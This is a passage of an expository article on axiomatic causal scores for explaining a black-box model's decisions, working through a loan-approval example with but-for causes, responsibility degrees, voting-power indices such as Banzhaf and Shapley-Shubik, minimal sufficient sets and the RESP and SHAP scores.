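# Axiomatic causal scores for the features behind a black-box model's decision

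## What does it mean for a feature to cause a model's decision?

An axiomatic causal score measures how much one input to a machine-learning model, such as an applicant's age or bank balance, contributed to a particular decision. The score is causal because it depends on what the decision would have been if the inputs had been different. It is axiomatic because researchers list the properties a good score should have, then prove which score has them. Any such score depends on a definition of what counts as a cause of a decision, and there are several competing definitions.

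Take a lender whose model looks at four facts about an applicant: Age, the Purpose of the loan, Credit (a credit score) and Bank (a bank balance). The model accepts an application if at least one of four rules holds:

1. Age is under 20 and Purpose is education.
2. Age is over 30, Purpose is real estate and Credit is over 700.
3. Credit is over 700 and Bank is over 300,000.
4. Age is over 25 and Bank is over 1,000,000.

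An applicant aged 22 wants to buy real estate. Her credit score is 0 and she has 50,000 in the bank. None of the rules holds, so the model rejects her.

The four inputs are the model's *features*, and the applicant's combination of values (22, real estate, 0, 50,000) is the *point of interest*. Here a feature is always an input to the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a different usage in research on the insides of neural networks, where a feature is any meaningful piece of information that one can extract from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer.

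The applicant does not know the four rules, and nobody needs to know them to compute causal scores. In *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020) treat a lender's model as a *black box*. It can be a decision tree, a neural network or any other program, as long as one can feed it values for the features and observe its output. The basic experiment is an *intervention*, in which one sets some features to chosen values, leaves the rest unchanged and observes the output.

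Intervening on a feature is different from comparing past applicants in the lender's files. If past applicants with high credit scores also tended to have large balances, comparing high scorers with low scorers would mix up the effects of the two features. Entering a credit score of 750 for this applicant, while keeping her balance at 50,000, isolates the effect of Credit. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, attribute a good deal of confusion about feature scores to not distinguishing observing from intervening.

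Changing some features while leaving the rest alone implicitly assumes that features do not cause one another. In reality, a change in someone's bank balance may well alter her credit score. In *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, Viswanathan and Zick (2021) derive three causal scores from axioms and make this assumption whenever the causal relations among the features are unknown. They point out that even if the assumption is false, the intervention still captures the direct effect of the altered features on the decision, though it misses any effect through other features. Under the assumption, one can work out the causes of a decision from the model's outputs alone.

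### Output and outcome

The inputs of a program cause its output. Janzing and colleagues concede that this remark seems trivial, but they think it is necessary because readers easily confuse the program with the world outside it. They distinguish a person's true features from the values entered into the algorithm. The two normally match, but an experimenter can enter 31 as a person's age without changing how old that person is.

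We can ask what causes the lender's model to reject an applicant, or what affects the real-world outcome the lender cares about, which is whether people repay. Suppose age has no influence on repayment. Age can still cause rejections, because the model uses it. Conversely, losing a job may cause many defaults, but unemployment cannot be one of the features that cause a rejection if the application form has no field for employment.

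Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the distinction precise by defining two ways a feature can be irrelevant. A feature is functionally irrelevant if the prediction function does not depend on it. It is causally irrelevant to the real response if setting it to different values leaves the distribution of that response unchanged. They argue that nobody should swap methods or benchmark them against each other without knowing that they target the same kind of irrelevance. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, examine the many explanation methods that measure how much a prediction changes when a feature moves from its current value to a baseline. As evidence about the real outcome, that change is only an association. It reveals a direct cause only under special conditions, which are hard to rely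 on when some relevant features are unobserved. A causal score for the rejection is therefore a poor guide to what makes people repay their loans. It answers the applicant's narrower question about the lender's model, which experiments on the model can settle.

### But-for causes

General causal claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, differ from claims about single events, such as that one man's smoking caused his cancer last year. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses this contrast to introduce *actual causality*, the causation of particular events. A model's rejection of one applicant is a particular event, so asking which features caused it is a question about actual causality. Lawyers' standard test for such cases is the but-for test, under which A caused B if, but for A, B would not have happened. The idea goes back at least to David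 Hume in the eighteenth century.

The but-for test can be applied to the applicant one feature at a time. Changing only her age would not get her approved, because at 19 she would still lack an educational purpose, and at 31 she would still lack both the credit score and the million. Changing only her purpose would not help, because she is 22. With a credit score of 750, she would still be too young for the second rule and have too little money for the third. With two million in the bank, she would still have too low a credit score for the third rule and be too young for the fourth. No single feature passes the but-for test, so by this test alone, nothing about the application caused its rejection.

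Applying the test to sets of features solves this problem. A *but-for cause* is a set of features where changing their values could change the decision, but changing only some of them could not. We can read the applicant's but-for causes directly from the rules.

| Rule | Conditions she already meets | Features that must change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Age, Purpose |
| 2 | Purpose | Age, Credit |
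| 3 | none | Bank, Credit |
| 4 | none | Age, Bank |

Changing both features in {Age, Purpose}, {Age, Credit}, {Age, Bank} or {Bank, Credit} can turn the rejection into an acceptance. Each of these four pairs is minimal because changing a single feature cannot do so. The two remaining pairs, {Purpose, Credit} and {Purpose, Bank}, fail because when Age stays at 22, only the third rule can produce an acceptance, and that rule requires changing both Credit and Bank. Every larger set contains one of the four pairs, so it is not minimal. The four pairs are therefore the but-for causes of the rejection.

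Minimality excludes unnecessary features from a cause. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, observe that without this condition, if lighting a match is the cause of a fire, then lighting a match and sneezing would be a cause too. In the loan example, {Age, Purpose, Bank} is not a cause because Bank is as unnecessary as the sneeze.

A *value function* gives each set of features a number for its joint effect on the decision. Here the number is 1 if changing the features in the set can flip the decision and 0 if it cannot. Write f for the model, with acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, and x for the point of interest. Then

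v(S) = max |f(x′) − f(x)|,

where x′ runs over all permitted inputs that agree with x on every feature outside S. Of the sixteen sets that one can form from four features, nine have value 1 in the example: the four pairs in the table, all four sets of three, and the full set. The other seven, including the empty set, have value 0.

Adding features to a set S never lowers v(S). If changing the features in T can flip the decision, and S contains T, then S can flip it too, because one can change the features in T and leave the rest of S as they are. Game theorists call a function with this property that takes only the values 0 and 1 a *simple game*. They devised simple games to study voting, with voters in place of features and v(S) = 1 for a coalition that can win. The minimal winning coalitions correspond to the but-for causes, so researchers who want to score features can use decades of work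 on measuring the power of voters. The but-for causes also determine v completely, since v(S) = 1 exactly when S includes a but-for cause.

Some information about the model is lost in v, which counts a change of one year and a change of a million dollars equally. The scores also depend on which changes are permitted. Changing the pair {Age, Purpose} alters the decision only if the applicant becomes younger than 20, which is a legitimate test of a black box but useless as advice. Viswanathan and Zick therefore restrict x′ to a set of feasible changes, which the user of the score must specify. If that set excludes getting younger, {Age, Purpose} is no longer a cause, the other three causes remain, and Purpose belongs to none of them. The restriction can also exclude inputs unlike anything in the training data, for which a model's outputs may mean very little.

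Bertossi and colleagues raise a related worry about letting any successful change count. They imagine that a bank turns down a customer, Alice. Among millions of earlier customers, a clerk finds one who matched Alice in everything except that he was born in Luxembourg, and who got the loan. Place of birth passes the but-for test, but it is a bad explanation, because nearly everyone else who matched Alice apart from birthplace was also turned down. They therefore average over the values that a feature takes in the population, so that a rare lucky value counts for little. The drawback is that the score then depends on an estimate of the population as well as on the model. With v as defined here, the result depends instead on which changes are considered feasible, but v has the advantage of separating whether a change could have altered the decision from how often it would have.

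### Two arsonists

The failure of single-feature tests is an old problem in the theory of causation. Halpern and Pearl illustrate it with two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. If the forest burns only when both matches are dropped, each match passes the but-for test, since there would have been no fire without it. But if either match is enough to burn the forest down, neither counts as a cause under the test, because the other would have started the fire anyway.

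Their solution is to run the test under a *contingency*, a hypothetical setting of other variables. An event is an *actual cause* if the outcome would have depended on it under some suitable contingency. If the second arsonist had stayed at home, the fire would have depended on the first, so the first arsonist is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the second. Further conditions require, roughly, that the outcome still occur under the contingency as long as the suspected cause stays in place, which ensures that the contingency alone does not change the outcome.

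The loan model behaves in the same way. If the applicant's credit score were 750, the model would still reject her at her current age, but it would approve her at 31. Age is thus an actual cause of the rejection, with a change in Credit as the contingency. Purpose, Credit and Bank are also actual causes, by similar reasoning.

Eiter and Lukasiewicz, and independently Hopkins, proved that under Halpern and Pearl's original 2001 definition, an actual cause is always a single variable with its value. This stopped being true when Halpern and Pearl revised the definition in 2005, and *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) corrects some looser statements in the literature on this point. Single-variable causes are a drawback when explaining a model's decision. The original definition yields the list Age, Purpose, Credit, Bank, but the applicant cannot tell from this list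 that changing Purpose and Credit together would achieve nothing, while changing Bank and Credit together would get her the loan. Viswanathan and Zick object that single-variable causes make it impossible to study how features interact, so they drop the contingencies and let sets of features be causes.

Halpern's later definition, from 2015, supports this move. It allows a contingency to freeze other variables only at the values they actually had. If either of two fire-starters would have been enough, removing one while freezing the other does not prevent the fire, so the pair is the cause and each fire-starter is only part of it. When features do not affect one another, freezing them makes no difference, because they stay at their actual values anyway. Under the 2015 definition, the causes are then exactly the minimal sets of features whose change would flip the outcome, which are the but-for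 causes of the loan example.

But-for causes of this sort cannot handle one kind of case. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Most people say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not, although his rock would have broken it a moment later. Halpern reaches that verdict by adding variables for whose rock hit. A program can have the same structure. It might check its rules in order and stop at the first one that an applicant satisfies, so a later rule that the applicant also satisfies is never checked. The order of checking is invisible from outside, and two programs that give the same answer to every input have the same but-for causes, whatever happens inside them. That is a limitation for an engineer who wants to know which line of code fired, but it seems the right result for a rejected applicant who wants to know what would have made a difference.

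### Degrees of responsibility

Under all these definitions, a feature either belongs to a cause or does not. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern wanted a measure that comes in degrees, and they motivate it with an election. If Mr. B beats Mr. G by 6 votes to 5, each of his six supporters could have changed the result alone, so each has degree of responsibility 1. If he wins 11 to 0, no supporter could have changed the result alone. A given supporter's vote becomes critical only after five others defect, which brings the count to 6 to 5.

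The *degree of responsibility* of a cause is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. In the 11–0 election, k is 5, so each voter's degree is 1/6. The but-for causes of that victory are the 462 possible groups of six voters, and the 6 in the denominator is the size of each group. In the 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters is a but-for cause alone.

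Chockler and Halpern say that their definition of responsibility takes no account of an agent's intentions or alternatives, so it does not measure moral responsibility. The degrees of responsibility are also not shares of a whole. Halpern remarks in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that they do not behave like probabilities. In the election example, they sum to 11/6 when eleven voters have a degree of 1/6 each, and to 6 when six voters have a degree of 1 each.

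The measure gives each of the rejected applicant's four features a degree of 1/2, because each becomes critical after one other change. Yet Age belongs to three of the four but-for causes, and Purpose to only one. The definition of a cause does not determine whether Age should therefore score higher, or whether the tie is right because only the size of the smallest change matters.

### What an axiom does

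Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causality is the "right" one, and anyone who proposes a score faces the same difficulty. Axioms make the argument more tractable. An *axiom* here is a property that somebody thinks every acceptable score should have. It need not be self-evident, and people do reject particular axioms. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which is to start with a set of desirable properties and then find the unique score that satisfies them.

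The properties we require of a score can determine its values. Suppose a simpler lender accepts anybody with a credit score over 700 and more than 300,000 in the bank, and ignores Age and Purpose although they are on its application form. Our applicant's rejection then has a single but-for cause, {Bank, Credit}. Suppose also that we want a score with three properties. A feature that belongs to no but-for cause scores zero (the *null feature* axiom). The score does not depend on the names or order of the features (*symmetry*). The scores of all features add up to a prescribed total, say 1 (*efficiency*). The null feature axiom gives Age and Purpose zero. Bank and Credit are interchangeable in the game, so by symmetry they score the same, and by efficiency they score 1/2 each. Without efficiency, any equal scores for Bank and Credit would satisfy the other two axioms.

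These three axioms no longer suffice when several causes overlap, so researchers add others, typically about how a score should change when a feature gains causes. A *characterisation theorem* proves that exactly one score, or one family of scores, satisfies a given list of axioms. The proof must show that the score satisfies every axiom and that any other score satisfying them would give the same numbers in every case. Anyone who rejects the score must then reject at least one of the axioms.

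The theorem does not show that the axioms are good ones, and some attractive lists of axioms cannot be satisfied by any score. The idea of a but-for cause does not require efficiency with a total of 1, meaning that the scores sum to 1, and the voters' scores in Chockler and Halpern's example violate it. The requirement seems harmless when there is a single cause to divide up.

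## How can many causes be turned into one score per feature?

The rejected applicant's four but-for causes fit in a short table, but most lists of causes are too long for one. The 11–0 election had 462 causes with eleven voters, and a model with twenty features can have as many as 184,756 for a single decision. Showing the applicant only one cause, such as {Age, Purpose}, would not tell her whether her bank balance played any part or whether her age mattered more than her credit score. Biradar and colleagues raise this problem with a similar loan. An *index* reduces the whole list to one number per feature. This loses some information, and indices differ in what they keep.

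### Counting but-for causes

The *responsibility index* of a feature is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest but-for cause that contains it, or zero if no but-for cause does. This is Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility again, since a feature in a cause of size k needs k − 1 other changes before it becomes decisive. All four of the applicant's features score 1/2, as before, because every cause is a pair. The index depends only on the size of a feature's smallest cause, so further causes of the same size or larger don't change the score.

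The game theorists Manfred Holler and Edward Packel developed the *Holler-Packel index* in the early 1980s. A feature's score is the number of but-for causes that contain it, regardless of their size, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of features. The divisor is the number of sets that contain any given feature, so the score cannot exceed 1. With four features, the divisor is 8, so age, which belongs to three causes, scores 3/8 = 0.375.

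The *Deegan-Packel index*, which dates from 1978, uses both the number and the size of the causes that contain a feature. One point per but-for cause is split equally among its members, and a feature's score is the sum of its shares, again divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. Age gets half a point from each of three pairs, so its score is (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2)/8 = 0.1875. Every cause in this example has two members, so the Deegan-Packel scores are half the Holler-Packel scores. The two indices can rank features differently only when causes differ in size.

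Dividing by 2ⁿ⁻¹ distorts comparisons between models, though not comparisons within one decision. Suppose the lender adds a fifth field to its form that the model doesn't use. The but-for causes stay the same but the divisor doubles, so Age's Holler-Packel score drops from 0.375 to 0.1875.

### Counting critical features

Viswanathan and Zick found that the number of causes dominates the Deegan-Packel index. They compare two models with five features each. In the first, feature 1 can flip the decision alone. In the second, it can do so only together with feature 2, 3 or 4, so it belongs to three causes of size two. Before division by the common constant, the index gives feature 1 a score of 1 in the first model and 3/2 in the second, even though feature 1 can't flip the decision alone in the second.

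The same thing can happen within one decision. If the but-for causes are {1}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} and {2, 5}, feature 2 scores 3/2 and feature 1 scores only 1.

In the first model, changing feature 1 together with feature 2, 3 or 4 also flips the decision, so the result can't be defended by saying that three ways to change a decision are worth more than one. The index leaves out these three sets because they are not minimal when changing feature 1 alone is enough. The remedy is therefore to count some larger sets, without rewarding features that contribute nothing to them.

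A feature is *critical* in a set if changing the features in the set can flip the decision but changing only the others cannot. A *quasi-minimal cause* is a set that can flip the decision and has at least one critical feature. Every feature in a but-for cause is critical. In the first of the two models, {1, 2} is a quasi-minimal cause in which feature 1 is critical and feature 2 is not, so it should count only toward feature 1's score.

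Nine sets of features can flip the applicant's rejection. In each of the four pairs, both features are critical. In {Age, Purpose, Credit} and {Age, Purpose, Bank}, only Age is critical, because the other two features cannot flip the decision without it, while Age and either one of them can. In {Purpose, Credit, Bank}, Credit and Bank are critical. {Age, Credit, Bank} and the full set have no critical feature, since each can lose any one feature and still flip the decision. The other seven sets are quasi-minimal causes, and Age is critical in five of them.

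Three older voting indices add up quasi-minimal causes in different ways.

The *Banzhaf index* comes from a 1965 law-review article in which John Banzhaf attacked weighted voting. A feature's index is the number of sets in which it is critical, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, so Age scores 5/8 = 0.625. This score is also a probability. If separate coin tosses decide whether each of the other three features may change, there is a 5/8 chance that letting Age change as well turns a fixed rejection into a possible acceptance.

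The *Shapley-Shubik index* (1954) is the Shapley value applied to simple games. Here one lets the features change one at a time, in random order, and asks which of them first makes acceptance possible. There are 24 orders. When Age comes second, it always plays that part, because it forms a but-for cause with each of the other features. That accounts for six orders. When it comes third, it does so unless Credit and Bank are the two before it, which accounts for four more. It never does so in first or last place. Age's score is 10/24, or about 0.417. In general, the index gives each set S in which the feature is critical a weight of

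(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!,

where |S| is the number of features in S.

R. J. Johnston's 1978 index splits one point equally among the critical features of each set. Age gets half a point from each of the three pairs and a whole point from each of the two triples in which it alone is critical, so its score is (3/2 + 2)/8 = 0.4375.

| Index | What it rewards | Age | Purpose | Credit | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
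| Responsibility | belonging to a small cause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Holler-Packel | belonging to many causes | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Deegan-Packel | belonging to many causes, small ones more | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Shapley-Shubik | being critical, with a weight for set size | 0.417 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Banzhaf | being critical in many sets | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
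| Johnston | being critical when few others are | 0.4375 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

Scores are comparable along a row but not down a column, because the row totals range from 0.5 for Deegan-Packel to 2 for responsibility. All the indices except responsibility rank Age first, Credit and Bank level next, and Purpose last, but the margins differ. Age scores three times as much as Purpose on the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices, five times as much on Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf, and seven times as much on Johnston. The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf rows are proportional only because, with four features, sets of two and sets of three happen to get the same Shapley-Shubik weight of 1/12. With more features, the Shapley-Shubik index gives more weight to very small and very large sets than to those in between.

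All three indices of critical features resolve the objection to Deegan-Packel. If {1} is the only but-for cause in the first of the two five-feature models, feature 1 is critical in all sixteen sets that contain it, so it scores 1 on each index. In the second model, it is critical in fourteen, so it scores 0.875 on Banzhaf, 0.75 on Shapley-Shubik and about 0.69 on Johnston. A feature that flips a decision alone never scores lower on these indices than another feature of the same decision. This is because replacing the other feature with the decisive one, in any set where the other is critical, gives a set of the same size that can flip the decision and has the decisive feature as its only critical member.

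Adding a feature that the model ignores doesn't change these indices either. It doubles both the number of sets in which Age is critical and the divisor, so the Banzhaf and Johnston scores stay the same. Inserting an irrelevant feature into an order also never changes which feature is decisive.

A drawback is that a feature's score now depends on causes it does not belong to. With five features and the single but-for cause {1, 2}, feature 1 is critical in eight sets and has a Banzhaf score of 1/2. If feature 3 can also flip the decision alone, feature 1 is no longer critical in any set that contains feature 3. Its Banzhaf score falls to 1/4, though it can still do everything it could do before. Its Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel scores do not change. The fall makes sense if influence is a matter of competition, but not if the score is meant to show what a feature can do.

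### From necessity to sufficiency

But-for causes describe what would have had to be different for the applicant to get the loan. One can also ask which facts about her were enough to guarantee the rejection. A set of features is sufficient if holding them at their actual values fixes the decision, whatever values the other features take. If no smaller part of the set is sufficient, it is a *minimal sufficient set*, which computer scientists also call an *abductive explanation*. Biradar and colleagues use these sets in place of but-for causes.

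We can derive the minimal sufficient sets from the but-for causes. Holding the features in S fixed guarantees the rejection exactly when changing the remaining features cannot flip it, in other words when no but-for cause lies wholly outside S. So S is sufficient if and only if it shares at least one feature with every but-for cause. The causes are {Age, Purpose}, {Age, Credit}, {Age, Bank} and {Bank, Credit}. A set that contains Age meets the first three and needs only Bank or Credit to meet the fourth. A set without Age must contain Purpose, Credit and Bank. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore

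{Age, Bank}, {Age, Credit} and {Purpose, Bank, Credit}.

This matches the lender's rules. For instance, as long as the applicant is 22 and has a credit score of 0, she is too old for the first rule and too young for the second and fourth, and her credit score is too low for the third. An auditor who suspected the lender of deciding on age alone could also see from the list that it does not, because no minimal sufficient set has only one member.

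Applying the indices to these three sets instead of the four but-for causes changes the scores. On the responsibility index, the features no longer all tie. Age, Credit and Bank stay at 1/2, but Purpose falls to 1/3 because the only minimal sufficient set that contains it has three members. On Holler-Packel, Age no longer leads, because Age, Credit and Bank each belong to two sets, while Purpose belongs to one. On Deegan-Packel, Age still leads narrowly, with 1 against 5/6 for Credit and Bank and 1/3 for Purpose, before the constant is applied.

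The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf scores stay exactly the same. To see why, let w(S) be 1 if holding S fixed guarantees the decision and 0 if it does not. Writing N for the set of all features, N∖S for the features outside S, and v for the value function from before,

w(S) = 1 − v(N∖S).

Game theorists call w the *dual* of v. Suppose Age is critical in S in the dual game, meaning that S guarantees the rejection but S without Age does not. Then changing the features outside S cannot flip the decision, but changing them together with Age can. So Age is critical in the original game in the set T that consists of Age and everything outside S. For example, {Age, Bank} in the dual game corresponds to {Age, Purpose, Credit} in the original one. This correspondence pairs off the sets one to one, so Age is critical in equally many sets in the two games and has the same Banzhaf index in both. Its Shapley-Shubik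 index is also the same, because S and T have equal weights. If S has s members, T has n − s + 1, and replacing s with n − s + 1 in the weight formula only swaps its two factorials.

The switch changes Johnston's index, because the pairing preserves whether Age is critical but not how many other features are. Age and Bank are both critical in {Age, Bank}, but only Age is critical in {Age, Purpose, Credit}. Age's Johnston score drops from 0.4375 to 0.375.

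The pairing also shows that a feature belongs to some but-for cause if and only if it belongs to some minimal sufficient set. A feature's necessity and sufficiency scores can differ, but the same features therefore score zero on both, provided that both permit the same inputs.

How much the choice matters depends on the decision. Biradar and colleagues describe another lender, which accepts anyone who meets any of three conditions: being over 20 and borrowing for education, having a credit score over 700, or having more than 50,000 in the bank. A 30-year-old who wants an education loan and has a credit score of 750 and 60,000 in the bank meets all three, so the minimal sufficient sets are {Age, Purpose}, {Credit} and {Bank}. Holler-Packel ties all four features at one set each, while the responsibility index gives Credit and Bank 1 each and Age and Purpose 1/2 each. To lose the loan, this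 applicant would have to change Credit, Bank and either Age or Purpose, so the but-for causes are {Age, Credit, Bank} and {Purpose, Credit, Bank}. On these causes, the responsibility index ties all four features at 1/3, while Holler-Packel counts two causes each for Credit and Bank and one each for Age and Purpose. The Shapley-Shubik index gives Credit and Bank 5/12 each and Age and Purpose 1/12 each for both the sufficient sets and the but-for causes.

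For a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change, but-for causes seem the better basis, since each is a set of changes that could work. Sufficient sets suit someone who wants to know how secure a decision is. A set of features is sufficient if every input that agrees with the applicant on those features gets the same decision. No sample of a black box's outputs can establish this, so researchers usually prove it from the model's internal structure. Showing that a but-for cause is minimal raises the same problem, because it requires showing that no input that changes only some of the cause's features flips the decision.

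### Which results stand in which version

The two approaches come from successive versions of one project. Viswanathan and Zick posted the work on but-for causes as a preprint in September 2021, and Gagan Biradar later joined them. They withdrew the preprint because they had rewritten it as the paper on minimal sufficient sets. The new paper appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and in the proceedings of AAAI, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence, in March 2024.

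The AAAI paper omits several parts of the withdrawn preprint: quasi-minimal causes, the objection to the Deegan-Packel index, the treatment of the Shapley-Shubik, Banzhaf and Johnston indices, and the sampling methods for estimating scores. It keeps responsibility, Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel, drops the division by 2ⁿ⁻¹, and adds tests against SHAP and LIME, two widely used explanation methods. Both versions contain uniqueness theorems for the three indices they share. The preprint's theorems apply to all simple games, and w is a simple game like v, so they still hold after the change from but-for causes to minimal sufficient sets.

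Other researchers arrived at two of the three indices without using axioms. Biradar and colleagues note that earlier work used the Holler-Packel count as a rule of thumb called the "hit rate". In 2023, Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey independently proposed "formal feature attribution" and a weighted version of it, which are the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices respectively.

### Averaging over changed values

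All six indices first reduce the model to a simple game. Bertossi and colleagues keep more information because they handle the Luxembourg case by averaging over the population.

For a rejected applicant, their *COUNTER* score of a feature is the probability that the model accepts her when one redraws that feature from the population and leaves the others alone. Writing L for the model with rejection as 1 and acceptance as 0,

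COUNTER(x, i) = L(x) − E[L(x′)],

where x′ agrees with x on every feature except i, and E is the average over the population. For the applicant in the running example, all four COUNTER scores are zero, because no single change can get her accepted.

The *RESP* score handles such cases by borrowing the idea of a contingency, a change to other features that leaves the rejection in place. If a feature's COUNTER score is zero, one first makes such a change to a set Γ of other features, then redraws the original feature's value and divides the probability of acceptance by 1 + |Γ|. RESP uses the smallest Γ that gives a nonzero result, with the values for Γ that make the result largest. When Γ is empty, RESP equals COUNTER.

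Invented figures show how RESP differs from the responsibility index. Suppose that 75% of the lender's applicants are over 25, half have credit scores over 700, 10% want an education loan, and 10% have more than 300,000 in the bank. Each of our applicant's features needs one other change, so each probability is divided by two. Age gets its highest score if we first raise her bank balance to two million. She is still rejected at 22, but redrawing her age gets her accepted 75% of the time, so Age has a RESP score of 0.375. Credit scores 0.25, after a change of age to 31. Purpose scores 0.05, after a change of age to 19, and Bank also scores 0.05, after a change of credit score to 750. Credit and Bank tie on all six indices, but RESP ranks Credit higher because good credit scores are more common in this population than large balances.

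The example also shows a weakness in RESP, which averages over the values of the feature being scored but uses the best values for the contingency, however rare they are. Age scores 0.375 because of a hypothetical two million that hardly any applicant has. The lucky value that Bertossi and colleagues wanted to discount can therefore still affect the score through Γ.

They compared RESP with SHAP, which applies the Shapley value to the model's average output. SHAP fixes the features at the applicant's values one at a time, in random order, and draws the rest from the population. It credits each feature with the average change in expected output when that feature is fixed. When a feature comes last in the order, the change it makes is exactly its COUNTER score. With n features, this happens in 1/n of the orders, so COUNTER enters SHAP with a weight of 1/n. The other terms in SHAP have no counterpart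 in RESP.

The main comparison used credit records from a public challenge run by FICO, the credit-scoring company. Bertossi and colleagues trained a model on 23 features and explained the 1,020 test cases that it rated as high risk. For each case they took the top four features according to each score and computed the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The average for RESP and SHAP was 0.263. Two lists of four have a coefficient of 0.14 if they share one feature and 0.33 if they share two, so the scores typically agreed on one or two features out of four. Exact SHAP and KernelSHAP, a fast approximation to it, reached only 0.44, so some disagreement is to be expected even between versions of the same score.

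It is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the scores themselves, because the two used different populations. For RESP, the researchers drew each feature independently according to its frequency in the data. RESP fails on actual records, because almost nobody in a dataset matches a given applicant on all features but one or two. For SHAP, they used the actual records, because exact SHAP was too hard to compute with independent features. The choice of population visibly affected the results. RESP most often ranked the number of months since the last credit inquiry (excluding the past week) as the top feature, while SHAP never did. Bertossi and colleagues attributed this difference to the use of actual records and conjectured that a better model of the population would remove it.

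The researchers compared both methods' explanations with a reference explanation taken from the internal weights of the same model. RESP's lists were closer to it than SHAP's on the Jaccard coefficient, 0.276 against 0.213. SHAP was slightly ahead on the share of cases with at least one feature in common, 88.5% against 86.8%, mainly because RESP gave no explanation for 101 cases after the researchers limited contingencies to one feature. The reference explanation is also open to question. In one case, the weights ranked two features about late payments highest, although no change to either could have altered the decision. Raising an external risk rating from 61 to 81 would have altered it, but the weights ranked that feature third. A causal score is designed to find features like the risk rating, so disagreement with the weights does not always count against it.

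In a second test, on credit-card fraud, the features were continuous, so the researchers had to sort their values into bins. RESP's top features hardly changed between 10 and 500 bins. SHAP's top features became more evenly spread as the bins got finer, because fewer records shared a bin with the transaction under study, leaving few to average over.

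## Which axioms single out each score, and are they reasonable?

All six indices rank Age first or tied for first, but they differ on how much more it matters than Purpose, and arithmetic alone will not settle that. Characterisation theorems show which properties single out each index, and one can accept or reject those properties. The theorems all assume that an index should add up causes, which is itself a claim about explanation.

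### When does a cause explain a decision?

Viswanathan and Zick defend their use of causes by appealing to the theory of explanation that Halpern and Pearl built on their theory of causation. In that theory, an explanation is always for somebody, who considers a range of situations possible. A candidate explanation must meet four conditions, which we can call consistency, causality, minimality and clarity. What the person wants explained must hold in every situation she considers possible. The candidate must be a cause of it in each of those situations where the candidate is true. No smaller part of the candidate may also meet this causality condition. She must not already know whether the candidate is true, since an explanation should tell her something new.

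If we apply these conditions unchanged to the rejected applicant and hold the lender's model fixed, no candidate counts as an explanation. She knows her own age, purpose, credit score and balance, so only one situation is possible for her. Consistency then holds automatically, because the model did reject her, and causality only requires a candidate to be a cause of this one decision. But clarity fails for every candidate, because she already knows everything on the application form. Halpern and Pearl accept the same result for a forest fire, where someone who already knows about all the storms and the spring rain has no explanation left to find, but it would be absurd for the applicant.

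She doesn't know how the model works. Halpern and Pearl borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which people ask why a Mr. Johansson has lung cancer. Someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer needs to hear that he worked with it for years, while someone who knows about his job needs to hear that asbestos causes cancer. The applicant resembles the person who knows about the job, so the uncertainty has to be about the model rather than the facts. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes a simple way to represent this, using an extra variable whose value determines which model applies. Relaxing clarity also has a precedent. In Halpern's later version of the definition, which *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) adopts, newness only separates nontrivial explanations from trivial ones.

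The causality condition also changes, because Viswanathan and Zick use but-for causes instead of actual causes. Minimality carries over as it is.

They add an argument for using all the causes at once. If we hold every feature that belongs to some but-for cause at its actual value, no change to the remaining features can flip the decision, because any set of features that could flip it would contain a but-for cause. The causes together are therefore sufficient for the decision as well as necessary. For the simpler lender, which looks only at Bank and Credit, this means that changing Age and Purpose cannot flip the decision. For our applicant, the result is nearly trivial, since her causes cover all four features and leave none to change.

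### Responsibility: from one cause to many

Let M(v) be the set of but-for causes, Mᵢ(v) the set of those that contain feature i, and sᵢ(v) the feature's score. The null feature axiom is that sᵢ(v) = 0 if Mᵢ(v) is empty, and symmetry is that s_π(i)(πv) = sᵢ(v) for any renaming π of the features.

Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, distinguish full symmetry from a weaker axiom, under which two features score the same if they are interchangeable within a single game. Suppose the causes are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Features 1 and 3 are not interchangeable, because adding 1 to {2} completes a cause and adding 3 does not. Full symmetry makes all four scores equal, because swapping the two pairs leaves the set of causes unchanged. The weaker axiom only makes the scores of 1 and 2 equal, and those of 3 and 4 equal. It is enough for all the proofs below.

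The responsibility index needs three more axioms.

*Minimum size monotonicity* requires that sᵢ(v) ≥ sᵢ(v′) if feature i belongs to at least one cause in each of the games v and v′, and its smallest cause in v is no larger than its smallest in v′. The feature's score is therefore the same in both games if its smallest causes are the same size. For example, age must score the same whether it belongs to one two-feature cause or three, provided that it can't flip the decision alone.

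*Unit efficiency* requires a score of 1 for any feature that can flip the decision by itself. In symbols, if Mᵢ(v) = {{i}}, then sᵢ(v) = 1.

*Contraction* concerns merging. Take a set T of two or more features, none of them null, and replace it with one feature [T] that changes all of them together. Writing v_[T] for the resulting game, the axiom is

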